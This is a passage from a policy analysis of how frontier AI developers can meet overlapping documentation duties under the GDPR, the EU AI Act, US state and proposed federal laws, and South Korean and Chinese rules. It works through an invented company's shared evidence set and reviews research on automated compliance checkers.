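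The GDPR gives some weight to outside codes and certificates, but only those approved under its own procedures, and the AI Act's Code of Practice has not gone through them. Article 35(10) of the GDPR can also excuse a company from a DPIA if lawmakers assessed the processing when they adopted the law that serves as its legal basis. A private company that trains on web pages under its legitimate interests does not rely on such a law, so it cannot use this exemption.

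A safety document can still be evidence. For example, the Model Report's description of how the company protects its weights may help show that it keeps personal data in the model secure.

An assessment under one law can create a need for a second document under another. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to manage systemic risks. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB considers that a DPIA is likely to be mandatory if a platform identifies such risks. The guidelines do not cover the AI Act, whose systemic risks can have little to do with personal data. But by the same reasoning, a developer that identifies privacy as a systemic risk of its model should expect a data protection authority to ask for a DPIA.

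### The European Parliament's study

The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned a study of how the AI Act fits with other EU digital laws. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the duties are reasonable on their own, but that several often apply to the same company for the same product. This overlap can make the requirements duplicated, inconsistent or unclear.

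On the GDPR, they identified three problems:

- Many projects that need a FRIA also need a DPIA, but the two differ in scope, procedure and supervising authority.
- Both laws require transparency and logging, which creates redundant work.
- It is unclear how companies should handle requests to see, correct or erase personal data that has become part of a model.

The study found similar overlaps elsewhere. A very large platform that offers a general-purpose model may have to assess risks under both the AI Act and the DSA, and companies covered by the EU's main cybersecurity directive may have to report the same incident under two laws. The AI Office's role also overlaps with those of data protection authorities, and the study questions whether the Office is independent enough, since it is part of the Commission.

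EU law also contains a stronger form of recognition. Graux and colleagues point to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets those rules can be presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, although the two do not align completely. Lawmakers could have used a similar presumption for the FRIA, but they chose the weaker word "complement".

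The study recommends that authorities issue joint guidance and recognise each other's assessments, including DPIAs and FRIAs. It also suggests modest amendments in the medium term to remove overlaps, and a long-term review of whether to consolidate the EU's digital laws.

Mutual recognition would help a hospital or a bank more than a frontier developer. A data protection authority could accept a FRIA's description of a system, but even with better coordination, it could not rely on the FRIA to show that the processing is necessary if the FRIA never addressed that question. The study's concern about cost is strongest for small companies, which it considers less able to absorb the burden than multinationals, and most frontier developers are multinationals.

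### The joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR

The Commission and the EDPB have promised the joint guidance that the study recommended, but they do not appear to have published even a draft as of early December 2026. Fazlioglu's (2026) overview of the two laws in *EU AI Act*, last updated on 28 October, links to the amended AI Act, the pending GDPR reform and the Parliament's study, but not to any joint guidelines.

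The guidelines are behind the timetable that officials suggested. In March, an EU official said they would not wait for lawmakers to finish amending the two laws, and expected a draft for consultation within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). By the middle of the year, a final version by the end of 2026 still seemed possible. That now looks unrealistic, since the EDPB's consultation on web scraping alone lasted about three months.

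Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, described the planned contents of the guidelines at a conference in Dublin. They will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. She said that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help a company meet some of the GDPR's accountability requirements. In the terms used above, that makes an AI Act document evidence under the GDPR.

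The guidelines could also confirm that an organisation may put its FRIA and DPIA in one document. Pažereckaitė added that an organisation that needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA, but not necessarily the reverse. One document would spare the hospital in Lyon some repetition, though the hospital would still have to answer both sets of questions. Nothing she described in the planned guidelines would let a Model Report replace a DPIA.

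### The proposed US federal law

The US Congress could replace the three state laws on frontier models with a single set of duties. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

In July they turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the June draft in several ways. The table compares the two, using the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* for most of the June provisions.

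| Subject | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Safety framework | Public, with a yearly review | The same |
| Transparency report | By release | By release, in machine-readable form |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
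| Risks from internal use | Confidential reports | Confidential summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier every six months | Yearly compliance audit; the very largest developers also need a licensed verifier |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Not required | Required every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same for most duties |
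| State laws affected | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Laws on developers' catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long states are barred | Three years | No end date |

The new definition of a large developer would change who has the heaviest duties. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under California law. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million in AI spending over three years would be large only under California law.

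The very largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. At least every six months, their verifier would have to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, while the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has kept its promises. The bill would also require any developer that redacts a public document to send the full version to the Commerce Department, which California does not require.

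#### Which state documents would remain

Trahan's office said in June that the draft would override California's AB 2013 and that the three frontier laws would be "federalized" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill would probably leave AB 2013 in place. It would stop states from requiring developers to disclose information about training when the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, but AB 2013 deals with matters such as copyright and personal information.

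California's privacy risk assessments would probably survive as well, because they do not concern catastrophic risk. A federal law would give the San Francisco company one American safety regime instead of three, but it would not affect the AI Act or the GDPR.

The bill's effect on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 is less certain. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the covered areas. A state could argue that a duty already in force is not new, but a court might well reject that argument, because a ban on *enforcing* laws makes little sense if it spares all the existing ones.

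#### The case for one national standard

Supporters want to avoid different rules in every state. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, said the bill would set "clear, uniform" standards. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports a similar argument for the June draft, that consistent national rules would support innovation and reduce fragmentation.

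A federal law would bring modest savings on frontier safety documents, because the three state laws are already similar. It would mainly remove differences in deadlines, filings and audits. It would save more if other states passed laws that departed from California's model.

A stronger argument, made by Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, is that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to write and enforce technical rules. His example is xAI's framework under SB 53, which describes the company's practices briefly and in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more. Under either federal proposal, officials could set minimum requirements for frameworks.

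Bullock also expects problems with the Illinois audits, because developers choose and pay their auditors, who may then compete to be the least demanding. Licensing could prevent this by setting rules on conflicts of interest and removing auditors who do poor work. The July bill only partly solves the problem, because it requires a licence for the verifiers of the very largest developers but not for the auditors who check whether other large developers comply.

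#### The case against

Critics object mainly to blocking state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". States acted on frontier AI while Congress did not, and Illinois added an audit that California had dropped. Illinois could not have done that if federal law had already barred states from legislating.

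The June draft's wording was also broad. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not separate a model's development from its use. For example, a chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains a model, and a court would then have to decide whether the law regulated development. Bullock considered the draft harmful overall for this reason, although he thought it reasonable to replace state transparency, incident and audit rules with equally strong federal ones.

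The July bill comes much closer to that exchange because it lists the subjects that states may not regulate. But it has three weaknesses of its own.

The bill's federal duties apply only above the computing threshold, while its limits on states cover AI models of any size. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and tests showed that it could help people make biological weapons, the bill would not require a transparency report, and a state could not require one either. Federal officials could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if better training methods made smaller models more dangerous.

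The second weakness is that California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement months before the federal one took effect. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework, but the section on state laws has no delayed start.

Third, the bill's ban on false statements covers only transparency reports, and only statements the developer knows to be inaccurate. SB 53's ban also covers misleading claims made elsewhere, such as a press release falsely stating that the company had followed its framework. General consumer protection law would still apply to such a claim.

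Congress could fix all three without giving up a national standard. It could limit the bar on state laws to models that the federal duties cover, start the bar when those duties begin, and restore the three-year limit so that Congress would have to review the results.

#### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July and lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

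The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. They would also need support from the Senate and the White House. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

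New York's law and the first parts of Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the bill would lapse. The San Francisco company should therefore prepare its January release under the state laws.

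## Building one evidence set: a worked example

Because the laws so rarely accept one document in place of another, a developer can save work mainly on the evidence behind its documents. It would keep one evidence set, containing all its test results, dataset entries and other proof about a model, and write every document from that set. The case for doing this has four premises:

1. The laws require many of the same facts.
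2. A company can record each of those facts once.
3. It can draw each document from the record.
4. The resulting documents meet each law.

The last premise is the weakest, because a company can write accurate documents about unlawful conduct.

### An invented developer and its evidence

Alder is an invented company with headquarters in California, $2 billion in annual revenue and an EU base in Dublin. It plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. Training took about 3 × 10^26 operations and used web pages Alder crawled, text it licensed from publishers, and conversations with its existing chatbot.

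Alder is therefore a large frontier developer under the three state laws and the provider of a model with systemic risk in the EU. It has signed the Code of Practice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads its supervision under the GDPR.

The table lists Alder's twelve evidence items two weeks before release. All the details are illustrative.

| Evidence item | What it contains | Owner | Version | Date |
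|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Name, versions, release date, digital fingerprint of the files | Release manager | 1.2 | 15 February 2027 |
| Training log | Computing power, time and energy for each stage of training | Infrastructure | 1.0 | 18 December 2026 |
| Design record | Architecture and training methods, with reasons | Research | 2.1 | 11 January 2027 |
| Dataset register | Origin, licence, size, contents and filters for each dataset | Data team | 4.0 | 18 December 2026 |
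| Crawl log | Domains, dates and the crawler's settings | Data team | 1.1 | 30 June 2026 |
| Data-flow map | Who receives personal data, where the data go, when Alder deletes them | Privacy | 3.0 | 24 August 2026 |
| Necessity tests | Whether less personal data, or invented data, would work as well | Privacy | 2.0 | 14 August 2026 |
| Memorisation tests | How much personal data testers could extract from the model | Privacy engineering | 1.3 | 22 January 2027 |
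| Capability tests | Results on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Safety | 2.0 | 5 February 2027 |
| Safeguard tests | How often testers got past the model's safeguards, and how | Safety | 2.2 | 12 February 2027 |
| Security controls | Protection of weights, training data and accounts | Security | 5.1 | 1 February 2027 |
| Use policy | Intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output | Product | 1.4 | 8 February 2027 |

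The dates reflect when the laws require the evidence. Version 1.0 of the necessity tests, dated February 2026, covered the web crawl that began in March. Version 2.0 added the user conversations before Alder started training on them in September.

### Which documents each item can serve

In the next table, "full" means Alder can copy, shorten or round the item without further work. "Partial" means the document uses the item but needs more facts, a different arrangement or new analysis. A dash means the document does not use the item. The marks are illustrative judgements, and another lawyer might change some of them.

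| Evidence item | Safety framework | Transparency report | Model Report | Model Documentation Form | EU training data summary | AB 2013 disclosure | GDPR record of processing | DPIA | Legitimate interests assessment | California privacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | – | Full | Partial | Full | Full | – | – | Partial | – | – |
| Training log | – | – | Partial | Full | – | – | – | – | – | – |
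| Design record | – | – | Full | Full | – | – | – | Partial | – | – |
| Dataset register | – | – | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Crawl log | – | – | – | Full | Full | Full | – | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Data-flow map | – | – | – | – | – | – | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Necessity tests | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Full | Full | Partial |
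| Memorisation tests | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Full | Full | Partial |
| Capability tests | – | Full | Full | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Safeguard tests | – | Full | Full | – | – | – | – | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Security controls | Partial | Partial | Full | – | – | – | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Use policy | – | Full | Partial | Full | – | Partial | – | Partial | Partial | Partial |

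The table leaves out the FRIA, which Alder's customers write, and incident reports, which need a record of the particular incident. It also omits GDPR notices, which would draw mainly on the dataset register and the data-flow map.

The ten documents use the twelve items 55 times, with 28 full uses and 27 partial ones. If a separate team gathered the evidence for each document, Alder would collect 55 pieces of evidence instead of twelve. The actual saving would be smaller than this suggests, because teams in most companies already share some information and each partial use still needs work.

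Most full reuse happens within one family of laws. Seven of the twelve items are useful for both the AI and the privacy documents, but only the security controls have a full mark in both.

### Whether the laws require the same facts

One objection is that the laws use similar words for different things. "Risk" means mass casualties or huge financial damage in SB 53, but it can mean one person's loss of privacy in the GDPR. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that tables matching one framework's requirements to another's often hide such differences. The paper compares the AI Act, a US government framework for managing AI risk and an international standard.

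Legal conclusions can differ between laws, but the facts behind them mostly don't. Whether Alder's crawler visited a particular blog on 9 April 2026 doesn't depend on which law applies. Writing "contains personal information: no" in the dataset register would be a mistake, because the answer can differ under California and European law. If the register instead describes a public blog that gives its author's name and discusses her health, each legal team can apply its own definition.

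#### Whether a GDPR programme already supplies the evidence

Some practitioners think companies already have much of what they need. Keith Enright, Google's former chief privacy officer, says in Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025) that GDPR work gave companies "many of the tools" for meeting new legal duties, and he expects the same to be true of the AI Act.

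A thorough GDPR programme would probably give Alder six of its twelve items: the dataset register, the crawl log, the data-flow map, the necessity tests, the memorisation tests and the security controls. But those six account for only 10 of the 26 uses in the AI documents. None of them covers the computing power used in training or whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

*One Compliance Program For Two Frameworks* (2026), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, also points out that GDPR records, however thorough, cannot supply the technical documentation the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The same is true of the Model Documentation Form.

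Enright's argument is more persuasive about skills than about content. A company that has written DPIAs for years already knows how to interview engineers, trace data and assign responsibility, but it still has to run the safety tests. Companies that have never handled personal data don't have that head start, as Bloomberg Government also notes.

### Recording each fact once

Recording a fact only once is hard because people give the same thing different names. Reuel and colleagues explain that one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources, so its results end up in unconnected records.

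Scores can be equally ambiguous. In one of their examples, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced section of the MATH-500 benchmark. Their system gives each model and benchmark a stable identifier and links each score to the exact part of the test and the scoring rule that produced it.

Alder can do the same in three steps:

1. It gives each model and dataset a **shared identifier**. The model is ALD-7, and a licensed newspaper archive is DS-14. Every evidence item and every document uses these identifiers, whatever the marketing department calls the product.
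2. It puts each item under **version control**. Staff never overwrite an old version, and each document lists the versions it used, so that corrections reach every copy.
3. It records **facts in their most detailed form**. The training log gives 2.80 × 10^26 operations for the main training run and 0.24 × 10^26 for later stages, not just "about 3 × 10^26". Anyone can add or round detailed figures later, but nobody can recover the details from a rounded total.

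This method will not work for some facts. An expert's opinion of how much a model helped her plan an attack may depend on the question she was asked, so Alder cannot reuse it to answer a different question. The evidence set should then contain the exact question and answer, and Alder may need a new interview for a new document.

### Drawing separate documents from the record

Alder keeps a field map for each law. It lists every required field, the evidence item that supplies it and any change the company must make. The table shows how one fact, the total of 3.04 × 10^26 operations, appears in several field maps.

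| Destination | What Alder does with the figure |
|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form, for the AI Office | Gives 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Model Documentation Form, for national authorities | Gives the order of magnitude, 10^26 |
| State laws on frontier models | Confirms that the total is above 10^26, but does not have to publish it |
| DPIA | Does not use it |

#### Whether a shared file hides legal differences

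Seyfarth Shaw warns against taking this approach too far. It recommends that companies use the same governance committee, supplier questionnaire, staff training and initial impact assessment interviews for GDPR and AI Act compliance. But it calls the two "siblings, not twins" and advises companies to keep separate registers and assessments for each.

If a merged assessment has only one box for "overall risk", a developer could enter "low" because the weapons risk is low, even though nobody has considered users' privacy.

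In Bloomberg Government's article, Alesya Nasimova, head of privacy at the financial company Brex, says she would instead find the overlaps between a DPIA and an AI Act conformity test and create one joint assessment. That could work for a bank's loan-scoring system, where both assessments concern the same applicants, but it would work less well for Alder, whose Model Report and DPIA concern different harms to different people.

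An evidence set avoids most of the problem if it contains measurements rather than verdicts. The memorisation item should state how many people's data testers extracted and how they did it, but it should not be marked "passed", since the privacy and safety teams may draw opposite conclusions from the same number. Each conclusion should go in a separate document with its own author and approval.

Dhiman recommends something similar, which he calls preserving the risk verdicts. A good internal score must not replace the legal classification, because a system can be high-risk under the AI Act even when a company's own measurements suggest little danger.

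#### Who can open each item

Alder also gives each part of an item an access level. Anyone in the company can read the use policy. The lawyers who write the Model Report can read the safeguard test results, but only a few safety staff can open the file that explains how testers got past the safeguards. Real conversations stay in a separate store with a deletion date, and the evidence set contains only the results.

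These limits matter more with a shared set, because a thief or a careless employee could otherwise find everything in one place. Outside software adds another risk. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* that compliance checkers may collect confidential descriptions of a company's systems without making clear how they store or reuse them.

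### When a retrained model makes a document out of date

Each evidence item lists the documents that depend on it. When someone changes an item, the people responsible for those documents receive a notice and decide whether to revise them. In the table above, changing the dataset register would trigger eight notices, and changing the capability tests would trigger two.

This can still fail. Suppose Alder retrains its model in June 2027 on recordings of 500,000 users' voice conversations to improve its recognition of regional accents. The architecture and the product name stay the same, so the engineers keep the identifier ALD-7. They add the recordings to an existing dataset entry for "user conversations" without creating a new version, and nobody receives a notice.

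The DPIA is now wrong in three ways. It describes text conversations, but a voice can identify someone even after Alder has removed the person's name. The memorisation tests it cites apply to the old weights. It also omits other people whose voices are audible in the background.

The safety framework is still accurate, and Alder would need to revise it only if the company changed its thresholds, methods or safeguards. But the framework commits Alder to testing every new or substantially modified model for dangerous capabilities, so the retrained model may need new tests. A manager who checks only that the framework is current could miss these tests and any resulting changes to the Model Report and the transparency report.

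Alder could prevent part of the failure by deriving the identifier from the model's weights, so that any retraining creates a new one. But the new weights do not exist until training has finished, and Alder must review the DPIA before it starts using the recordings. Alder therefore also needs a rule that no team can start training on a new kind of personal data until the privacy team has reviewed the request.

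### Research on automating the work

Software could do some of the mapping. Researchers have tested tools that compare a description of an AI system with the text of several laws, and others have worked on machine-readable formats.

#### PASTA

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that checks one description of an AI system against five sets of rules: the EU AI Act, the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act, Colorado's AI Act and a Canadian bill that never became law. The user fills in a form with 23 sections on subjects such as intended uses, data and human oversight. A language model then compares each section with each relevant article and scores the apparent violation from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (critical).

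The tool keeps its results for each law separate to avoid blending duties that may conflict. Checking a system against all five laws took less than two minutes and cost about $3.

To test the tool's accuracy, the researchers asked three lawyers to score 324 pairs, each made up of a section from one of three forms and an article from the AI Act or the California privacy law. The tool's violation scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the lawyers' median scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The tool's scores were within one point of the lawyers' in 94% of cases.

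The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the agreement was on minor issues, so a tool that gave nearly everything a low score could also come close most of the time. PASTA tended to understate severe violations, which is more dangerous than overstating them. The lawyers agreed only moderately with each other, so their median is an imperfect standard. PASTA used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer models may do better.

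Twelve AI practitioners also tried PASTA on their own systems, taking 28 minutes on average to fill in the form. Seven said they were familiar with AI policy, but five of them had overlooked major duties that the tool then identified, so it seems useful as a reminder. One participant said that if PASTA flagged a problem, they might delete the relevant passage from their documentation, which would improve the score without changing the system.

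Yang and colleagues did not test PASTA on any of the state laws on frontier models, the Code of Practice or the 2026 version of the AI Act. Alder could add them, because PASTA treats each law as a separate module. Adding the full AI Act took about two minutes and cost $4.44. But PASTA assesses only what a company writes about its system, so it could not verify whether Alder's capability tests had taken place.

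#### Public compliance checkers

Tao and colleagues examined 12 publicly available tools that claim to check compliance with the AI Act, most of them online questionnaires. They used six invented cases, including a company that offers a general-purpose model, and collected 48 reports from eight of the tools.

The tools handled the classification of systems better than the duties that follow from it. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited practices and on which systems count as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the high-risk requirements that depend heavily on evidence, such as risk management, data governance and record-keeping. Nine covered the definition of a model with systemic risk, but only six covered the provider's duties.

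None of the tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on an older language model, but classified the same system correctly when running on a newer one. The researchers conclude that such tools can help people get started but may create a false sense of compliance.

Most of these tools serve small companies, and some are marketed only for classifying a system, so the study does not show how well specialised software would work for Alder. Its recommendations are still relevant. A tool should record the facts it received, its assumptions and each step of its reasoning, so that someone can repeat the assessment when the facts or the law change. It should also keep dated versions of the legal rules. Alder's field maps need dated versions too, because the AI Act changed in July 2026.

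#### Documents that computers can read

*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) identifies 18 pieces of information needed for a DPIA, such as purposes, people affected, data transfers and retention periods, and compares them with the information needed for a FRIA.

Much of the description was the same in the DPIA and the FRIA, including the purposes, data, people, scale of use and safeguards. The legal basis appeared only in the DPIA. The FRIA needed further details, such as non-personal data, the system's origin, its user interface and planned changes. Their earlier work found that 22 of the 25 high-risk uses in the AI Act would require a DPIA and that the other three might.

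This is an analysis of the legal texts, not a test of a working tool, but it gives a plausible list of fields for a shared database. A companion paper, *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Rintamäki and Pandit, 2025), expresses the FRIA in a standard, machine-readable vocabulary. It builds on the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which developers have already used in tools for DPIAs. If Alder described its data in this vocabulary, a hospital using its model could import the description instead of retyping it.

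More modestly, *TechOps* (2025) provides templates for the AI Act's technical documentation that include fields for user data and DPIAs. Even a link from the dataset register to the relevant DPIA would have helped Alder notice its mistake with the voice recordings.

### Whether the documents then meet each law

A complete evidence set does not by itself make processing lawful. Alder could not rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis if its users' interests outweighed its own, even if it had proved that real conversations improve its chatbot, described its safeguards accurately and completed every field of its legitimate interests assessment.

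This objection defeats the premise as stated, but a weaker premise is defensible. The evidence set can provide the facts each document needs, provided that someone adds the legal analysis and the company's conduct matches what it writes. Alder's evidence set does not contain the argument that the model's risks are acceptable, the balancing of users' interests, or the names of those who approved the California assessment. Almost none of the safety framework comes from the set, because the framework consists mainly of decisions about what Alder will do.

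Dhiman accepts the same limit on his proposal to use one set of controls and evidence for several frameworks, which he calls "structural, not legal". He illustrates the proposal with a medical system and a credit-scoring system, but leaves the question of how much duplicated work it would save real companies to future research.

#### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 add

Two international standards can help a company manage an evidence set. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its use of AI. According to Dhiman, the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives and requires organisations to assess risks, keep documented information, review their performance and correct problems.

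It would give Alder a routine for maintaining the set. Someone would have to be responsible for each item, approve new versions and check that the update notices work. An internal audit might have found that the engineers were reusing the identifier ALD-7.

An accredited body can certify a company under the standard, usually for three years with annual checks. The certificate shows that the company's management system meets the standard, not that a particular model complies with the AI Act. Colorado's original AI Act let companies use the standard as part of a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

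ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. Its contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes intended and unintended uses, data quality, models, where people will use the system, whom it affects, benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. One annex explains how to use the guidance with ISO/IEC 42001, and another contains a template.

The most relevant annex explains how to align this assessment with others. In the final draft, ISO/IEC divided the annex into guides to coordination, alignment and mapping. Alder could use these guides to plan its DPIA and California privacy assessment together. They would be less useful for the Model Report, which needs detailed test results and a justification for releasing the model.

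Both standards are voluntary, but they could also serve a direct legal purpose, since the state laws require a safety framework to describe how the developer uses national and international standards.

### Testing the set on South Korea and China

Alder designed its evidence set for Europe and the United States. If the set contains the right basic facts, it should also be useful under laws elsewhere. The table applies it to South Korea's AI Basic Act and to two Chinese texts, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL).

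| Requirement | Evidence items that help | What Alder would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| **South Korea:** manage safety risks throughout the life of a high-performance model and submit the results | Training log, capability tests, safeguard tests, security controls | A monitoring plan and a report for the Korean ministry |
| **South Korea:** extra duties for high-impact uses, such as hiring and lending | Design record, dataset register, use policy | A user protection plan, human oversight and, where possible, an impact assessment |
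| **South Korea:** tell people when they are using generative AI | Use policy | Notices and labels for Korean users |
| **China:** explain the source, size and types of training data, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works, if the authorities ask | Dataset register, crawl log, design record | The rules that workers followed when they labelled data |
| **China:** prevent banned content; complete a security assessment and algorithm filing if the service could influence public opinion | Safeguard tests, in part | Tests for content banned in China, and the filing itself |
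| **China:** assess the impact on personal information | Data-flow map, necessity tests, memorisation tests, security controls | Proof of consent, and a separate legal analysis |

#### South Korea

South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three tracks, one of which sets safety requirements for frontier models. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 operations or more, the same order of magnitude as in the US state laws. Alder's training log already contains the operation count needed to check the model against this threshold.

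Meeting the threshold alone may not trigger the safety obligations. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft rules combined it with further conditions, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes additional risk-based criteria. A developer that meets all of them must take safety measures throughout the model's life and submit the results. Alder could draw much of that submission from the evidence behind its Model Report.

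The act has another set of duties for "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring, loans and school assessment. One system can fall under both sets of duties, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the act distinguishes companies that develop AI from those that build products on it. If a bank in Seoul used Alder's model to screen loan applicants, Alder would therefore have to work out which duties belonged to the bank. Alder's evidence set contains no information about those applicants.

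The set would save Alder a good deal of work in South Korea, but not all of it. For example, a foreign company may also need to appoint a representative in the country. Alder should prepare before the March release because the grace period for fines, which the Ministry of Science and ICT promised would last at least a year, could end before then.

#### China

The Chinese rules are harder to meet with a single evidence set. The Interim Measures have applied since August 2023 to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 19, the authorities can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithm. Alder could answer most of their questions from its dataset register and design record.

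Article 4 prohibits many kinds of content, including content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or damages national unity. Alder's safety evidence does not cover this. Its capability and safeguard tests would be of limited use, because a model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still produce political content that is illegal in China. Alder would also have to decide whether it was willing to build such restrictions at all, which depends on its values and not on how well it keeps records.

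Articles 55 and 56 of the PIPL require an impact assessment for several kinds of processing, including the use of sensitive information. The assessment must cover the purpose and necessity of the processing, the effects on people and the protective measures. Alder's DPIA evidence would supply many of these facts.

Its legitimate interests assessment would not help under the PIPL, which has no general legitimate interests basis. Article 13 lists consent and several narrower grounds. Article 27 allows reasonable use of information that people have made public, unless they refuse, but requires consent if the use would have a major effect on their rights. If a company relies on consent to process sensitive information such as health data, Article 29 requires separate consent.

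Suppose a user in Shanghai asks Alder's chatbot about her cancer treatment. If she were in Europe, Alder might have recorded that it offered her a way to object to training on her question. In China, Alder would need to know whether she had given separate consent to that training. The evidence set has no field for separate consent, and if she didn't give it, Alder cannot add it afterwards.

A central evidence set could conflict with the PIPL, which restricts transfers of personal information out of China. Article 41 also prohibits companies from giving information stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. Alder should therefore keep Chinese users' conversations out of the set it uses to answer American and European regulators.

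*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compares more than 40 laws, standards and other documents, including both Chinese texts. It finds overlapping controls but also overlapping penalties, because a single decision by an AI system can break several laws at once. If Alder's dataset register wrongly described user conversations as licensed text, the error could appear in its documents for Brussels, Sacramento, Seoul and Beijing. Items that more documents depend on should therefore be checked more carefully.
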